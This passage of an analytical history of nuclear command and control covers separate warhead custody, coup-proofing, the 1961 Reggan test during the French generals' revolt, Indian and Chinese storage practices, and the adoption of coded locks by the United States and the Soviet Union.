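| Custodians authenticate their order, open the vault and load the bombs onto trucks | 1 hour | One attack on the depot could destroy every bomb |
| A guarded convoy drives to the base | 2 hours | Satellites, spies or rebels may spot the convoy |
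| Custodians and air force officers compare their orders, and the custodians hand over the bombs | 15 minutes | Bombs, aircraft and crews are now in one place |
| Technicians attach the bombs to the aircraft and test the connections | 1 hour 30 minutes | The aircraft cannot leave until the technicians finish |

The whole process takes five hours, and an enemy missile could arrive in less than one. The bombs are therefore useful for retaliation only if the depot and the road survive the first attack. If a country scatters 60 missiles on 60 launchers but stores all the warheads in two depots, an enemy who knows where the depots are has to destroy only two targets. More depots would reduce that danger but would need more guards and custodians, any of whom might be disloyal.

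Some states also store a warhead's nuclear core apart from the explosives that set it off. A thief who breaks into one store then gets only part of a bomb, but the separation adds an assembly step before launch.

A leader can save time by ordering the handover of warheads early in a crisis. But an article in South Asian Voices (2026) warns that an adversary may take the assembly of weapons as a sign of hostile intent. An early handover also ends the separation before the leader has decided to use the weapons, and returning the warheads would require transporting them again.

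### Rulers who fear a coup

A ruler who fears his own generals more than a foreign attack may accept these delays. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines what the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did to prevent military coups. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in the last one and was still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

These rulers gave relatives and members of trusted communities the posts that plotters would most need. They also built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies that watched the military and each other. Each agency reported directly to the ruler, so no single chief could control what the ruler heard.

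According to Quinlivan, the second army has to be strong, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the centres of power, and it should report to the ruler through channels outside the defence ministry. It does not have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia put much of its regular army in military cities near the borders and stationed National Guard units between those troops and the capital.

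Quinlivan's account concerns ground troops, but the same reasoning applies to warheads. If a rival service holds them, a rebellious missile commander can't threaten the capital with nuclear attack. The custodians only have to hold the depot or disable the warheads before he gets in, not defeat him in battle. Rivalry also gives each service a reason to report suspicious behaviour by the other.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing measures keep rulers in office longer but leave the general risk of a coup high. Even a ruler who gives the warheads to a rival service should therefore expect that the service may one day have to choose between him and his challengers.

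### Tight control and delegation

In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, Feaver (1992) offered a framework for working out how new nuclear states would control their weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders deny lower commanders the ability to use the weapons. Under delegative control, commanders have that ability, whether or not they have permission to use it. Separate custody makes control assertive physically, and a coded lock can do so technically if the top leaders keep the codes to themselves.

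The choice depends partly on what a state fears most. Narang (2020) notes that some states must be able to rely on their nuclear forces in the worst case, so their arrangements may change as a crisis develops. Feaver and David Arceneaux later added a middle category, conditional control, in which leaders keep weapons under central control in peacetime but, early in a crisis, hand over the ability to use them. They put Pakistan in this category and classed India and China as assertive.

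Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that an early handover makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses an established red line, because preparing the forces for use removes some of the barriers against unwanted use. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), Narang objects to sorting states into two categories. He argues that every state gives up the ability to use its weapons at some point, so the important difference is when. With separate custody, this happens when the custodians hand over the warheads, which makes the moment easy to identify.

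### Custodians or code holders

A coded lock lets a ruler trust fewer people with the ability to release weapons than separate custody does, since a few officers can hold the codes, while a custodial service needs guards, drivers and technicians at every depot. It also lets him release weapons faster, because he can have a code sent by radio instead of having warheads delivered by convoy.

But a lock gives power to the people who design it and to those who hold its codes. A ruler who isn't an engineer has to take the technicians' word that no hidden second code will open it, and has to trust the code holders not to make copies. A warhead missing from a depot is fairly easy to notice, but the ruler may not find out that a code has been copied until someone uses it.

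Keeping the only code himself would solve that problem, but his death could then leave the arsenal locked. If he shares the code, its other holders gain influence over the succession. In his volume with Sokolski, Tertrais recounts that when President Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his security chief, Alexandr Korzhakov, illegally took Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Korzhakov reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." The briefcase was a communications device and did not necessarily enable him to launch anything, but he evidently thought it worth having while the president was incapacitated.

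### France in April 1961

General Thiry, in charge of the French nuclear device at Reggan during the generals' revolt, had to choose sides. In the popular story, France rushed the test of 25 April 1961 to keep the device from the rebels. The story goes back at least to a 1968 article by Donald Brennan, and Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) retells it.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, repeated the story before conversations with former French officials convinced him it had never happened. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), which announces his later book on the episode, presents the reason for the timing as an open question. Tertrais accepts neither the popular story nor the claim that it was baseless. He uses participants' testimony and information from the French Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that developed the device.

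The revolt brought the test forward. An order of 30 March had allowed it from 24 April, but the commission then postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work. The generals seized Algiers during the night of 21 to 22 April. President de Gaulle learned of the coup early that morning, and before noon officials in Paris and Reggan were discussing an earlier test. A commission document dates the formal order to 23 April.

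The haste probably contributed to the poor result. A classified French report gives several estimates of the yield between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, against an expected 6 to 18. Pierre Billaud, the commission's chief representative at the test, blamed the low yield on heat and sand-laden wind, which made the neutron burst that starts the chain reaction come five microseconds too early. He said that in normal circumstances the test should have been postponed.

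De Gaulle's motive is harder to establish. Three men who had worked with him, including his defence minister Pierre Messmer, said that he wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was in charge. He expected the coup to last no more than three days, so a demonstration had to come quickly. Tertrais adds that if de Gaulle had feared the rebels would capture the device, he would have ordered it destroyed at once. The military exercises and other experiments went ahead as planned. This evidence is fairly strong, though the three men spoke some thirty years later and may have preferred to remember a show of strength rather than a precaution.

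The popular story fits events at Reggan better. Jean Viard, who directed the technical team, feared that the rebels would use the device as a bargaining chip. Yves Rocard, who helped found the French nuclear programme, wrote that the decision was meant to clear the site of any atomic bomb. On 23 April the base learned that General Mentré, who commanded French forces in the Sahara, had joined the rebels. His headquarters ordered every unit in the region, including the test site, to obey the rebels.

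Some soldiers at the base openly sympathised with the revolt. The site commander, Colonel Celerier, kept the armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. When the device had to go to the test tower, Viard sent a heavily guarded convoy with nothing on board, while an engineer drove the nuclear package there in his own small Citroën.

Thiry hesitated, and an unfavourable wind forecast gave him a reason not to fire on 24 April. Billaud suspected that he used it as an excuse to wait and see which side would win. He fired the device shortly after six the next morning. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

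The arrangements at Reggan partly resembled separate custody. The group in charge of the test reported to the defence ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission in Paris, had its own communications link, and depended on Algiers only for supplies. But for territorial defence and public order, the base answered to the Sahara command, which had joined the rebels. The staff therefore had two superiors who gave opposite orders.

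The nuclear package and the conventional explosives were in separate stores 200 to 300 metres apart. An automatic mechanism in the tower, about 50 kilometres away, would join them, and the military controlled the key that started it. Rebels who captured one store would have had only components, but they could still have claimed to have the bomb.

### Changing sides, collusion and seizure

If Thiry had obeyed the rebels, the custodian would have changed sides. Tertrais thinks the device was never really at risk, partly because the coup collapsed so quickly and partly because he finds no evidence that the rebels planned to capture it. But he points out that their best course was to win the coup first. Most French forces in Algeria, including those at Reggan, would then have come under their command, and they would have gained the device without a fight. A custodian who obeys the government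 is little protection against a faction that has become the government or convinced the custodian that it has.

The two organisations may also collude, although their separate commanders make this less likely than collusion within one crew. The two chiefs may belong to the same political faction or accept the same forged order. Joint exercises, which they need for a smooth release, also give their officers regular chances to get to know each other.

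Separate custody can also fail if one organisation seizes what the other holds. This is a serious danger for custodians because an army usually has more troops than a storage service. The dedicated guards at Reggan apparently amounted to a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes, and their main protection was the desert. Tertrais estimates that the rebels would have had to fly perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men about 1,000 miles south while they needed their troops to hold the coastal cities. A depot on the edge of a capital would not have that protection, so a coded lock would help there.

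Custodians could also seize a launcher from the army. They would then have both the warhead and the launcher, although they may lack the training to fire it. A ruler who arms the custodians heavily enough to resist the army makes such a seizure easier.

### India's scientists and submarines

A government can also end the separation so that its weapons are ready sooner. Outside accounts of India's arsenal have usually said that civilian atomic scientists held the nuclear cores, defence scientists held the rest of the warheads, and the armed services had the aircraft and missiles. In 2001 the analyst Ashley Tellis called India's posture a "recessed deterrent" because nobody could launch a weapon without first assembling it.

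This arrangement suited India's government, which distrusted its military and had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. *Practice Makes Deterrence* (Singh, 2026) describes civilian control of the Indian arsenal as overzealous. If India planned to fire only after an enemy's nuclear attack, it could tolerate some delay, provided enough of the scattered parts survived.

New missiles have made the division harder to maintain. India now has missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile and serve as its launcher. According to South Asian Voices, canisters shorten launch time from hours to minutes. India's World's *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?* cites a 2018 paper in which Narang argued that canisters imply the warhead is already fitted to the missile. He noted that an official video of a January 2015 test of the Agni-V missile showed the seal intact until launch. A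 test video can't show what is inside operational missiles, but scientists can't keep a sealed missile's core in a distant vault if crews are to fire it within minutes.

Separate custody is harder to maintain with submarines, because a submarine on patrol can't collect its warheads from a depot without giving up the concealment that makes it useful. India's third ballistic missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, entered service on 3 April 2026. A country needs at least three to keep one always at sea, because the other two will be in maintenance or in transit (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

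Singh thinks that fitting the warheads only in a crisis would be difficult for India and could provoke an attack on the submarines before they left port, or at best signal escalation to a rival. He recommends fitting them for peacetime patrols, with more robust communications and stricter vetting and training of crews. India would then have to trust the navy more, because it would no longer have the physical barrier of keeping the warheads separate.

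India may already have started to deploy a small number of warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their paper, *World nuclear forces*, estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. SIPRI counts 12 of them as deployed and 178 as stored. India's World notes that all of SIPRI's earlier yearbooks had counted the entire arsenal as stored.

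Outlook Business (2026) reported that India "has deployed" the 12 warheads, which is stronger wording than SIPRI's. The Indian government had not confirmed any deployment when India's World published its account in June 2026. Even if the estimate is right, more than nine-tenths of the arsenal remains in storage, although some stored warheads may be easier to join to missiles than before.

Once the warheads are aboard, nobody ashore can withhold them. India could send custodians to sea with each boat, but they would live among the crew and could not remove the warheads if the captain rebelled. A coded lock is the obvious substitute. An article in South Asian Voices suggests that India and China may retain political control through permissive action links while giving some forces the physical means to retaliate, but it gives no evidence that either country has such locks on its submarines.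 Political control and the ability to retaliate can also conflict, as they did in Britain's last-resort policy.

### China's central storage

China has had reason to keep warheads away from its missile troops. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, its new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, and the warhead exploded. Some regarded this as an unauthorized test, according to the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais. The country's nuclear research centre had split between two factions the month before. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, most of them in central and regional storage, but that it may have deployed up to 34. They cite American assessments that a few mobile missile battalions may carry warheads during peacetime exercises, and private statements by American officials that a submarine on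 near-continuous patrol may be armed. China is also developing the ability to launch after it detects incoming missiles but before they land, and warheads in a depot could not reach their launchers in time.

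## How the United States moved from civilian custody to locks

After the Second World War, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held every American nuclear weapon. The need for speed, which now also strains separate storage in India and China, had ended this arrangement by 1967. The armed forces then held all the weapons, and the government was fitting coded locks to those in Europe.

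The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote the official account of the transfers, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The office was part of the Pentagon, which won the dispute, but the history sets out both sides' arguments at length.

### The case for civilian custodians

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the Army handed its stockpile over to the commission in the last weeks of that year. Commanders could not use weapons they did not have, whatever their orders. The act allowed the president to return weapons to the armed forces if he thought national defence required it. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces assertive control in the United States to this law.

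Supporters of civilian custody thought that it would make a better impression abroad and that scientists would cooperate more readily with a civilian agency. They also believed that such a powerful weapon should be held by civilians who answered directly to the president. Some wanted to prevent abuse by senior officers. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were complicated and that the people who inspected them also had to recognise how to improve them, which he believed soldiers could not learn to do.

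General Kenneth Nichols made the military's case in 1948, arguing that men could not rely on the bomb in battle unless they had handled, assembled and repaired it. He also drafted a memorandum warning that if two masters control one function, confusion may cause someone to fail to act. Nichols was worried that the bomb would not be ready when the president wanted it, which is the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

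The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 strengthened his argument somewhat. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States. In July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused for reasons that included public policy, the close link between custody and weapon research, and the general state of the world.

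Even then, the civilians depended on soldiers. Around 1950 one storage site, Site Baker, had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including some 200 guards and two bomb assembly teams of 77 men each. The soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision, and it had no plan for doing the work without them. The eleven civilians could not have held the site by force, and at most could have noticed an irregular order, objected and telephoned Washington.

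### How the commission lost the weapons

Early American bombs held their fissile material in a removable capsule. Elliott explains that without the capsule, the bomb was only a conventional explosive. The military could therefore keep most of a bomb at a forward base while the commission kept the capsule in the United States, and the first transfers followed this division.

| Year | What the armed forces received |
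|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without capsules, for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers |
| 1951 | A small number of capsules, for Guam |
| 1953 | More capsules, for carriers and for bases where the United States needed no other government's consent |
| 1959 | All weapons stationed with the forces, which brought the military's share to about 82 percent of the stockpile |
| 1967 | The rest |

The commission had little say in the 1951 decision. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for capsules, he called the White House and learned that Truman had already decided to agree. By then, at least one commissioner thought the commission's custody was "an empty concept".

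From 1957, according to Elliott, the United States built its weapons with the fissile material sealed inside. This was the part that civilian custodians could most easily withhold, and they could no longer keep it in a different country from the rest of the bomb. They could still guard a sealed bomb or, on some types, hold back a plug that the arming circuit needed.

Short warning times did as much to weaken civilian custody. The commission's weapons were useless in a surprise attack unless it could release them at once, and a practice alert in June 1955 showed serious delays. In April 1956 President Eisenhower approved an automatic procedure. The custodians had to hand over every finished weapon, without waiting for his specific approval, if one of several senior military commanders declared a defence emergency. A revised agreement of 1960 required an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher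 authority and a code word that the commission had given its custodians in advance. This authorization code let the custodians check the order, but they had no right to judge whether it was wise.

In 1955 Eisenhower let the military station thermonuclear weapons with its forces, but he kept those with yields above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Civilian custodians therefore had to live at bomber bases and aboard warships. The Pentagon objected that a civilian on a ship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From the autumn of 1956 the commission instead appointed the commanding officers of the bases and ships as its custodians. Civilian custody of these bombs became mostly nominal, because the officers who held them for the commission also commanded the units that would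 use them.

By 1966 the commission had about 1,800 weapons, some 6 percent of the stockpile, and kept them at eight military sites. Its own chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the Defense Department, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson approved the transfer in February 1967, and the commission and the department signed the new agreement in March. The official history also gives a broader reason. Warheads were now on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes. Requiring a civilian to release each warhead would have made the missiles much less useful.

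### Allied aircraft and American sentries

In Europe, custody meant keeping American weapons from allies as well as from American troops. In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to stock American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law barred any foreign government from possessing one, so American soldiers were to keep custody of the warheads until ordered to release them.

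NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control over access that getting at the weapon would take an act of force, but it did not specify how much force. For slower weapons, such as the Honest John rocket, the custodian could keep the arming plug until release. Forces on alert did not have time for this. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with two aircraft per squadron ready to leave within fifteen minutes and American bombs already on board. Some longer-range missiles also had their warheads fitted, and needed two keys to launch, one American and one allied.

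American officials disagreed about whether this was legal. Representative Chet Holifield, of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted that a bomb on a parked aircraft might still be in American custody, but not once the aircraft had taken off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought possession became joint as soon as the bomb was loaded. The Defense and State Departments saw no violation in either case, provided the aircraft took off only under agreed rules when an attack was imminent.

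Late in 1960 Holifield took a subcommittee to Europe on an inspection trip, joined by Harold Agnew of Los Alamos. Accounts of the best-known episode are hazy on the details but consistent in outline. On a German airfield, the inspectors found an aircraft on alert with a German pilot in the cockpit and live American nuclear weapons aboard. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

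Agnew's advice was sound, since another pilot could have replaced the first. It also showed how little protection the legal definition guaranteed, because the act of force needed to take the weapon would have been against only one teenager.

In 1958 the Pentagon had assured Congress that the nuclear components would be kept separate from the aircraft and missiles. Two years later complete weapons were on foreign aircraft, and nobody had told the committee until after the new procedures had started. In an angry report, the subcommittee questioned whether the alert arrangements complied with the law and recommended a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe. Agnew described how to build one in his January 1961 memorandum.

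### Memorandum 160

The report reached Washington as John F. Kennedy was taking office. He doubted whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons for allied forces until plans for locks were under way. Kennedy's staff also issued a memorandum on 6 April 1961 about protecting the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*.

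The freeze lasted about a year. The Pentagon argued that the allies had already bought aircraft and missiles in reliance on American promises, and that refusing them warheads would badly strain the alliance. In April 1962 Kennedy let the shipments resume. In the same order, he told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to urgently develop and install locks.

National Security Action Memorandum 160, issued on 6 June 1962, committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. This was the fifth option that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him. The Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money from Congress to pay for the locks.

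The main worry behind the locks was certainly that an ally or the Soviet army would capture the weapons, but Wiesner also wanted to stop a lone psychotic, who might be American, and to prevent unauthorized firing by American as well as allied troops. Bellovin (2004) therefore goes a little too far in *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, when he argues that the locks were meant to prevent the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is probably right, though, that Kennedy could not have sold Congress a device aimed at his own generals.

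### Why the military gave way

The armed forces long resisted locks. They feared that a lock might jam or a code might not arrive, leaving them unable to use a weapon they needed. Nichols had earlier made the same complaint about divided control. A distant code holder would have much the same power to delay a commander as the civilian custodian at the storage site once had.

The commanders changed their minds because locks let them put weapons in places that were too risky for unlocked ones. NATO planned to defend West Germany close to its eastern border, which Bellovin thinks was impossible with conventional forces alone. The alliance relied instead on short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and portable mines, which had to be with the forward units. A Soviet armoured attack might overrun those units in the first days, or a junior officer about to lose his position might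 fire a nuclear shell out of desperation. Keeping the weapons in a few guarded depots would prevent both, but an enemy could destroy the depots.

Locks eased both problems. In a crisis, commanders could scatter the weapons so that a single strike would not destroy them, while keeping them locked until an order to fire came. If the Soviet army captured a locked shell, it would not have the code, whereas a custodian sent forward with an unlocked shell could have been captured along with it.

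Locks gave the military freedom of movement and the president control over the weapons' use, provided that commanders did not receive the codes at the start of every alert.

### Did locks replace the custodians?

The United States had largely ended civilian custody of its nuclear weapons before electronic locks were available to replace it. By 1959 the military held about 82 percent of the stockpile, two years before Agnew's memorandum and three years before Memorandum 160. Allied aircraft were on alert with American bombs by July 1960. Sealed designs, missiles and the fear of surprise attack had led to the transfer to the military.

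The role of locks in the last transfer, in 1967, is less clear. The official reasons were staff, money and speed, not locks. But according to the history, the commission's work with the Pentagon on safety, security and control had made the change easier. The commission developed the locks, so they may have helped, but at most they affected the final 6 percent.

Locks had a stronger effect in Europe. Kennedy had stopped shipments of nuclear weapons for allied forces, and he let them resume only as he ordered the locks. The number of weapons then grew quickly. In May 1965 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told NATO ministers that more than 5,900 were in Western Europe, and that deliveries over the following year would bring the total to roughly twice the January 1961 level. The demand for these weapons came from commitments that Eisenhower's administration had made in the late 1950s,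 but the locks removed one of the better reasons for refusing to meet it.

American custodians stayed at the allied bases in Europe when locks were added, though they had already lost most of their power to stop anyone. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians left altogether. The European arrangement was closer to what the 1960 inspectors had asked for.

### A slow rollout

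Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. American custodians controlled the warheads, while Turkey controlled the missiles. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Such an order works only if the commander has time to carry it out.

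In March 1963 the government gave the lock programme the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. Progress was still uneven, and a June 1965 order again told the Pentagon to put locks on the weapons in continental Europe as soon as practicable. The work was to begin with weapons on alert aircraft, where the inspectors had found the problem five years earlier.

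In 1974 fighting broke out between two members of NATO, presumably Greece and Turkey. The American defense secretary learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the region had no permissive action links, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. Memorandum 160 had addressed this danger twelve years earlier. Fitting the remaining locks took about two more years.

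By the early 1970s officials were also taking the danger from American insiders more seriously. By 1976 or 1977 they had added coded controls to the long-range bombers and strategic missiles, mostly as switches on the aircraft or missile rather than locks in the warhead.

A lock could still offer little protection. According to Tertrais, about half the American weapons in Europe in 1981 still had mechanical locks, which had four digits. At ten seconds a try, one person could try all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours, so the guards had to prevent anyone from spending a day alone with a weapon. When Senator Sam Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base in the mid-1970s, demoralised soldiers told him about regular drinking and drug use among its guards.

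### The code of eight zeros

The best-known story about American launch codes comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s. He claimed that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation that would have fired the missiles, set every unlock code to 00000000. In Elliott's retelling, McNamara had insisted on the locks, but the command chose the zeros so that the locks would not slow a launch in a crisis, which left them ineffective until 1977.

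The US Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code. Bellovin was not surprised by the story, because he knew how much the Pentagon worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch. That worry makes the story plausible but is not independent evidence for it. Parts of the popular version are certainly wrong. Elliott writes that the locks had been in place for nearly twenty years by 1977, but The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman* describes an August 1963 memorandum that put off the decision to install them until a feasibility study was ready. By 1977, they can't have been in place for more than about fourteen years.

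Bellovin mainly objects that Blair confused two kinds of lock. The Minuteman code controlled the launch of the missile, not the warhead, so it was not a PAL code. If the story is true, the code would not have stopped a launch crew for years, but that does not mean anyone could have unlocked a bomb in Germany by entering zeros.

The distinction matters for the history of PALs, but neither kind of lock prevents unauthorized use if everyone knows the code. An outsider would try eight zeros first, and an insider would already know the code. An inspector who examined the missile's hardware would still have found a working lock.

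Headquarters could have disabled the safeguard in this way with only the right to choose the code. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar mistake in 1956, when it appointed bomber base commanders as custodians of their own bombs. If Blair is right, Strategic Air Command held the code for its own missiles, and the lock gave the president only as much control as the command chose to leave him.

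## Soviet adoption of electronic locks

The Soviet Union also took its nuclear weapons away from the civilians who made them, but gave them to a separate organisation inside the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, rather than to the forces that would fire them. The directorate still stores Russia's warheads and releases them to the forces. Soviet engineers later added coded blocking devices, electronic locks that prevent launch or arming until higher command sends a code. It is much harder to establish when they added these locks, and to which weapons, than for American locks.

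### Custody before locks

For most of the 1950s, the Soviet nuclear industry held the warheads. The first bombs were stored as components that specialised crews had to assemble before use. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) suggests that releasing the warheads required a joint decision by the top political and military leaders.

In 1958 the defence ministry took over the central storage bases and the warheads in them. According to Verkhovtsev (2011), in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons"), the principles of the new system have hardly changed since. The ministry divides the work on warheads between different bodies, admits only a few people to each part of it, inspects everything and keeps it secret. At least three people take part in any operation on a warhead, following a written sequence under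 the rule "listen, do, check".

Verkhovtsev, a former head of the directorate, writes that there has never been an accident or other emergency with the country's warheads. But Podvig lists three submarines lost at sea with 25 nuclear weapons, and a submarine missile that exploded in 1977 with its warhead attached. Verkhovtsev's claim could be true only of warheads in the directorate's custody. *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, an article about the directorate's soldiers, describes some of them as competent and others as careless.

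These soldiers lived apart from the rest of the army. In Scripps News' *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, Podvig recalls that their Soviet nickname was "deaf and dumb", because they were supposed to hear nothing and say nothing. They spent their whole careers at one site. This probably made it harder for a missile commander to befriend a custodian, though it also meant the custodians at each site knew one another very well.

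Before the Soviet Union adopted electronic locks, its early land-based missiles stood on duty without warheads. In outline, a strike would have begun with an order from the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, containing an authorization code. The unit would have compared this code with one it already had. Custodians would then have taken a warhead out of storage, driven it to a meeting point and fitted it to the missile.

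This arrangement was slow, but that was less of a problem for the Soviet Union than it would have been for the United States, because Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which would give the custodians time to hand over the weapons. According to Podvig, Soviet bombers never stood alert or flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board. In the navy, however, from the late 1950s, crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles when the weapons went aboard a ship.

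Writers disagree about whether the KGB, the Soviet security service, also held warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* (1991) refers to military and KGB troops that "now control the weapons". A CIA informant (1963) said that the army's artillery directorate ran warhead storage and that a general there coordinated site security with the KGB. He was describing storage of both conventional and nuclear warheads, and may not have known about the secret 12th Main Directorate, but he and Verkhovtsev both say the military held the warheads. The KGB's main role was more likely supervision, since The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* (1992) reports that it had people throughout the armed forces, especially in the strategic rocket forces.

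### Armed missiles in silos

The custodians had a smaller role from the second half of the 1960s, when missiles were deployed in silos. They installed the warhead once the missile was in its silo, then transferred custody of the armed missile to its crew. The launch order would arrive over the general military communications system. Podvig says only that blocking devices came "much later" than the early deployments, so for some years Soviet crews may have had armed missiles with neither a custodian nor a coded lock to prevent an unauthorized launch, a gap similar to one in the United States.

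In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to rely on absorbing an attack and then retaliating, which required a command system that would still work after nuclear explosions. Its designers considered how many people should take part in a launch decision, and they wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig learned of this target from an interview in 2002. The target shows that the designers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish whether they met it.

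### Conflicting evidence on locks

Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs of their own and relied on people watching people. An account by the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov implies that the Soviets also had technical controls.

Evidence from the last months of the Soviet Union supports Gribkov. In September 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that, according to Bruce Blair and a colleague named Pavlov, all Soviet long-range weapons on land and at sea had electronic locks that opened only with special codes from the leadership. Norris, in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (1992), cites various Soviet accounts that all strategic weapons had such locks.

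The evidence is weaker for tactical weapons. *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Soviet military newspaper, asserted on 19 December 1991 that they all had locks. The country was breaking up and foreign governments were worried about its arsenal, so the newspaper had a reason to sound reassuring. Norris writes more cautiously that most tactical weapons were "believed" to have locks.

Nikolai Sokov, writing in the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, gives a more specific account based on the recollection of one navigator who had served on the Su-24M, a strike aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs. The navigator described how a crew would arm its bombs in 1991. A team from the storage site would perform the first step before take-off, and the crew would complete the process as it approached the target, using codes from an envelope.

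Submarines are the most doubtful case. Tertrais states that Soviet captains could launch without outside input until the early 1990s, which contradicts Blair and Pavlov. Material from the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States cites a CIA warning from the 1990s that some Russian submarine crews might still be able to launch on their own. Some classes of submarine may have received locks before others, or the crews may have had the codes on board.

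*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, describes codes that release long-range missiles and bombers. It warns that almost no information about the Russian command system is public. The chapter relies heavily on an earlier book by Blair, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The dates in the table show when people reported a lock, because no firm dates of introduction are public.

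| Weapons | Evidence of a coded blocking device | Likely place of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles on land | Blair and Pavlov in 1991, Norris in 1992 | Launcher |
| Submarine missiles | Blair and Pavlov in 1991, but Tertrais and the CIA point to exceptions | Launch system on the boat |
| Long-range bombers | Soviet accounts cited by Norris in 1992, and the 2001 chapter | Unclear |
| Bombs for the Su-24M | The navigator's description of 1991 | Weapon or aircraft |
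| Other tactical weapons | *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 1991 | Unclear |

The Soviets seem most likely to have adopted electronic locks for land-based missiles in the 1970s or early 1980s. By then, crews had missiles fitted with warheads, and engineers were building the new command system. Reed's claim is hard to accept for these weapons, unless he meant only that the Soviets had no locks inside the warheads.

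### From the leader to the launcher

A launch in response to an attack would have involved three stages of permission and unlocking:

1. **The leader's permission.** The General Staff's command centre warns the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who confer over a secure network. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. This connects the channels through which a launch order can travel. Until then, the forces are physically unable to carry out such an order.
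2. **The General Staff's codes.** After confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the leadership may order a launch. The General Staff sends out the order with an authorization code, a code for the chosen type of strike, and enabling codes.
3. **The unblocking of the launchers.** The enabling codes reach the missile launchers directly or through the chain of command, and relay stations pass them to submarines and bombers.

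Pavlov told a US Senate subcommittee that each action had a time limit, and that the blocking system switched itself back on if the time ran out. This would avoid the American problem of recalling codes after crews have received them. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Soviet missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy them after an accidental or mistaken launch. American missiles had such charges only on test flights.

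Kazbek is the communications system that connects the people and headquarters involved in decisions about nuclear use. Its best-known part is the Cheget, a portable console that entered service in 1983 and that journalists call the nuclear briefcase. The Communist Party's general secretary (later the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one.

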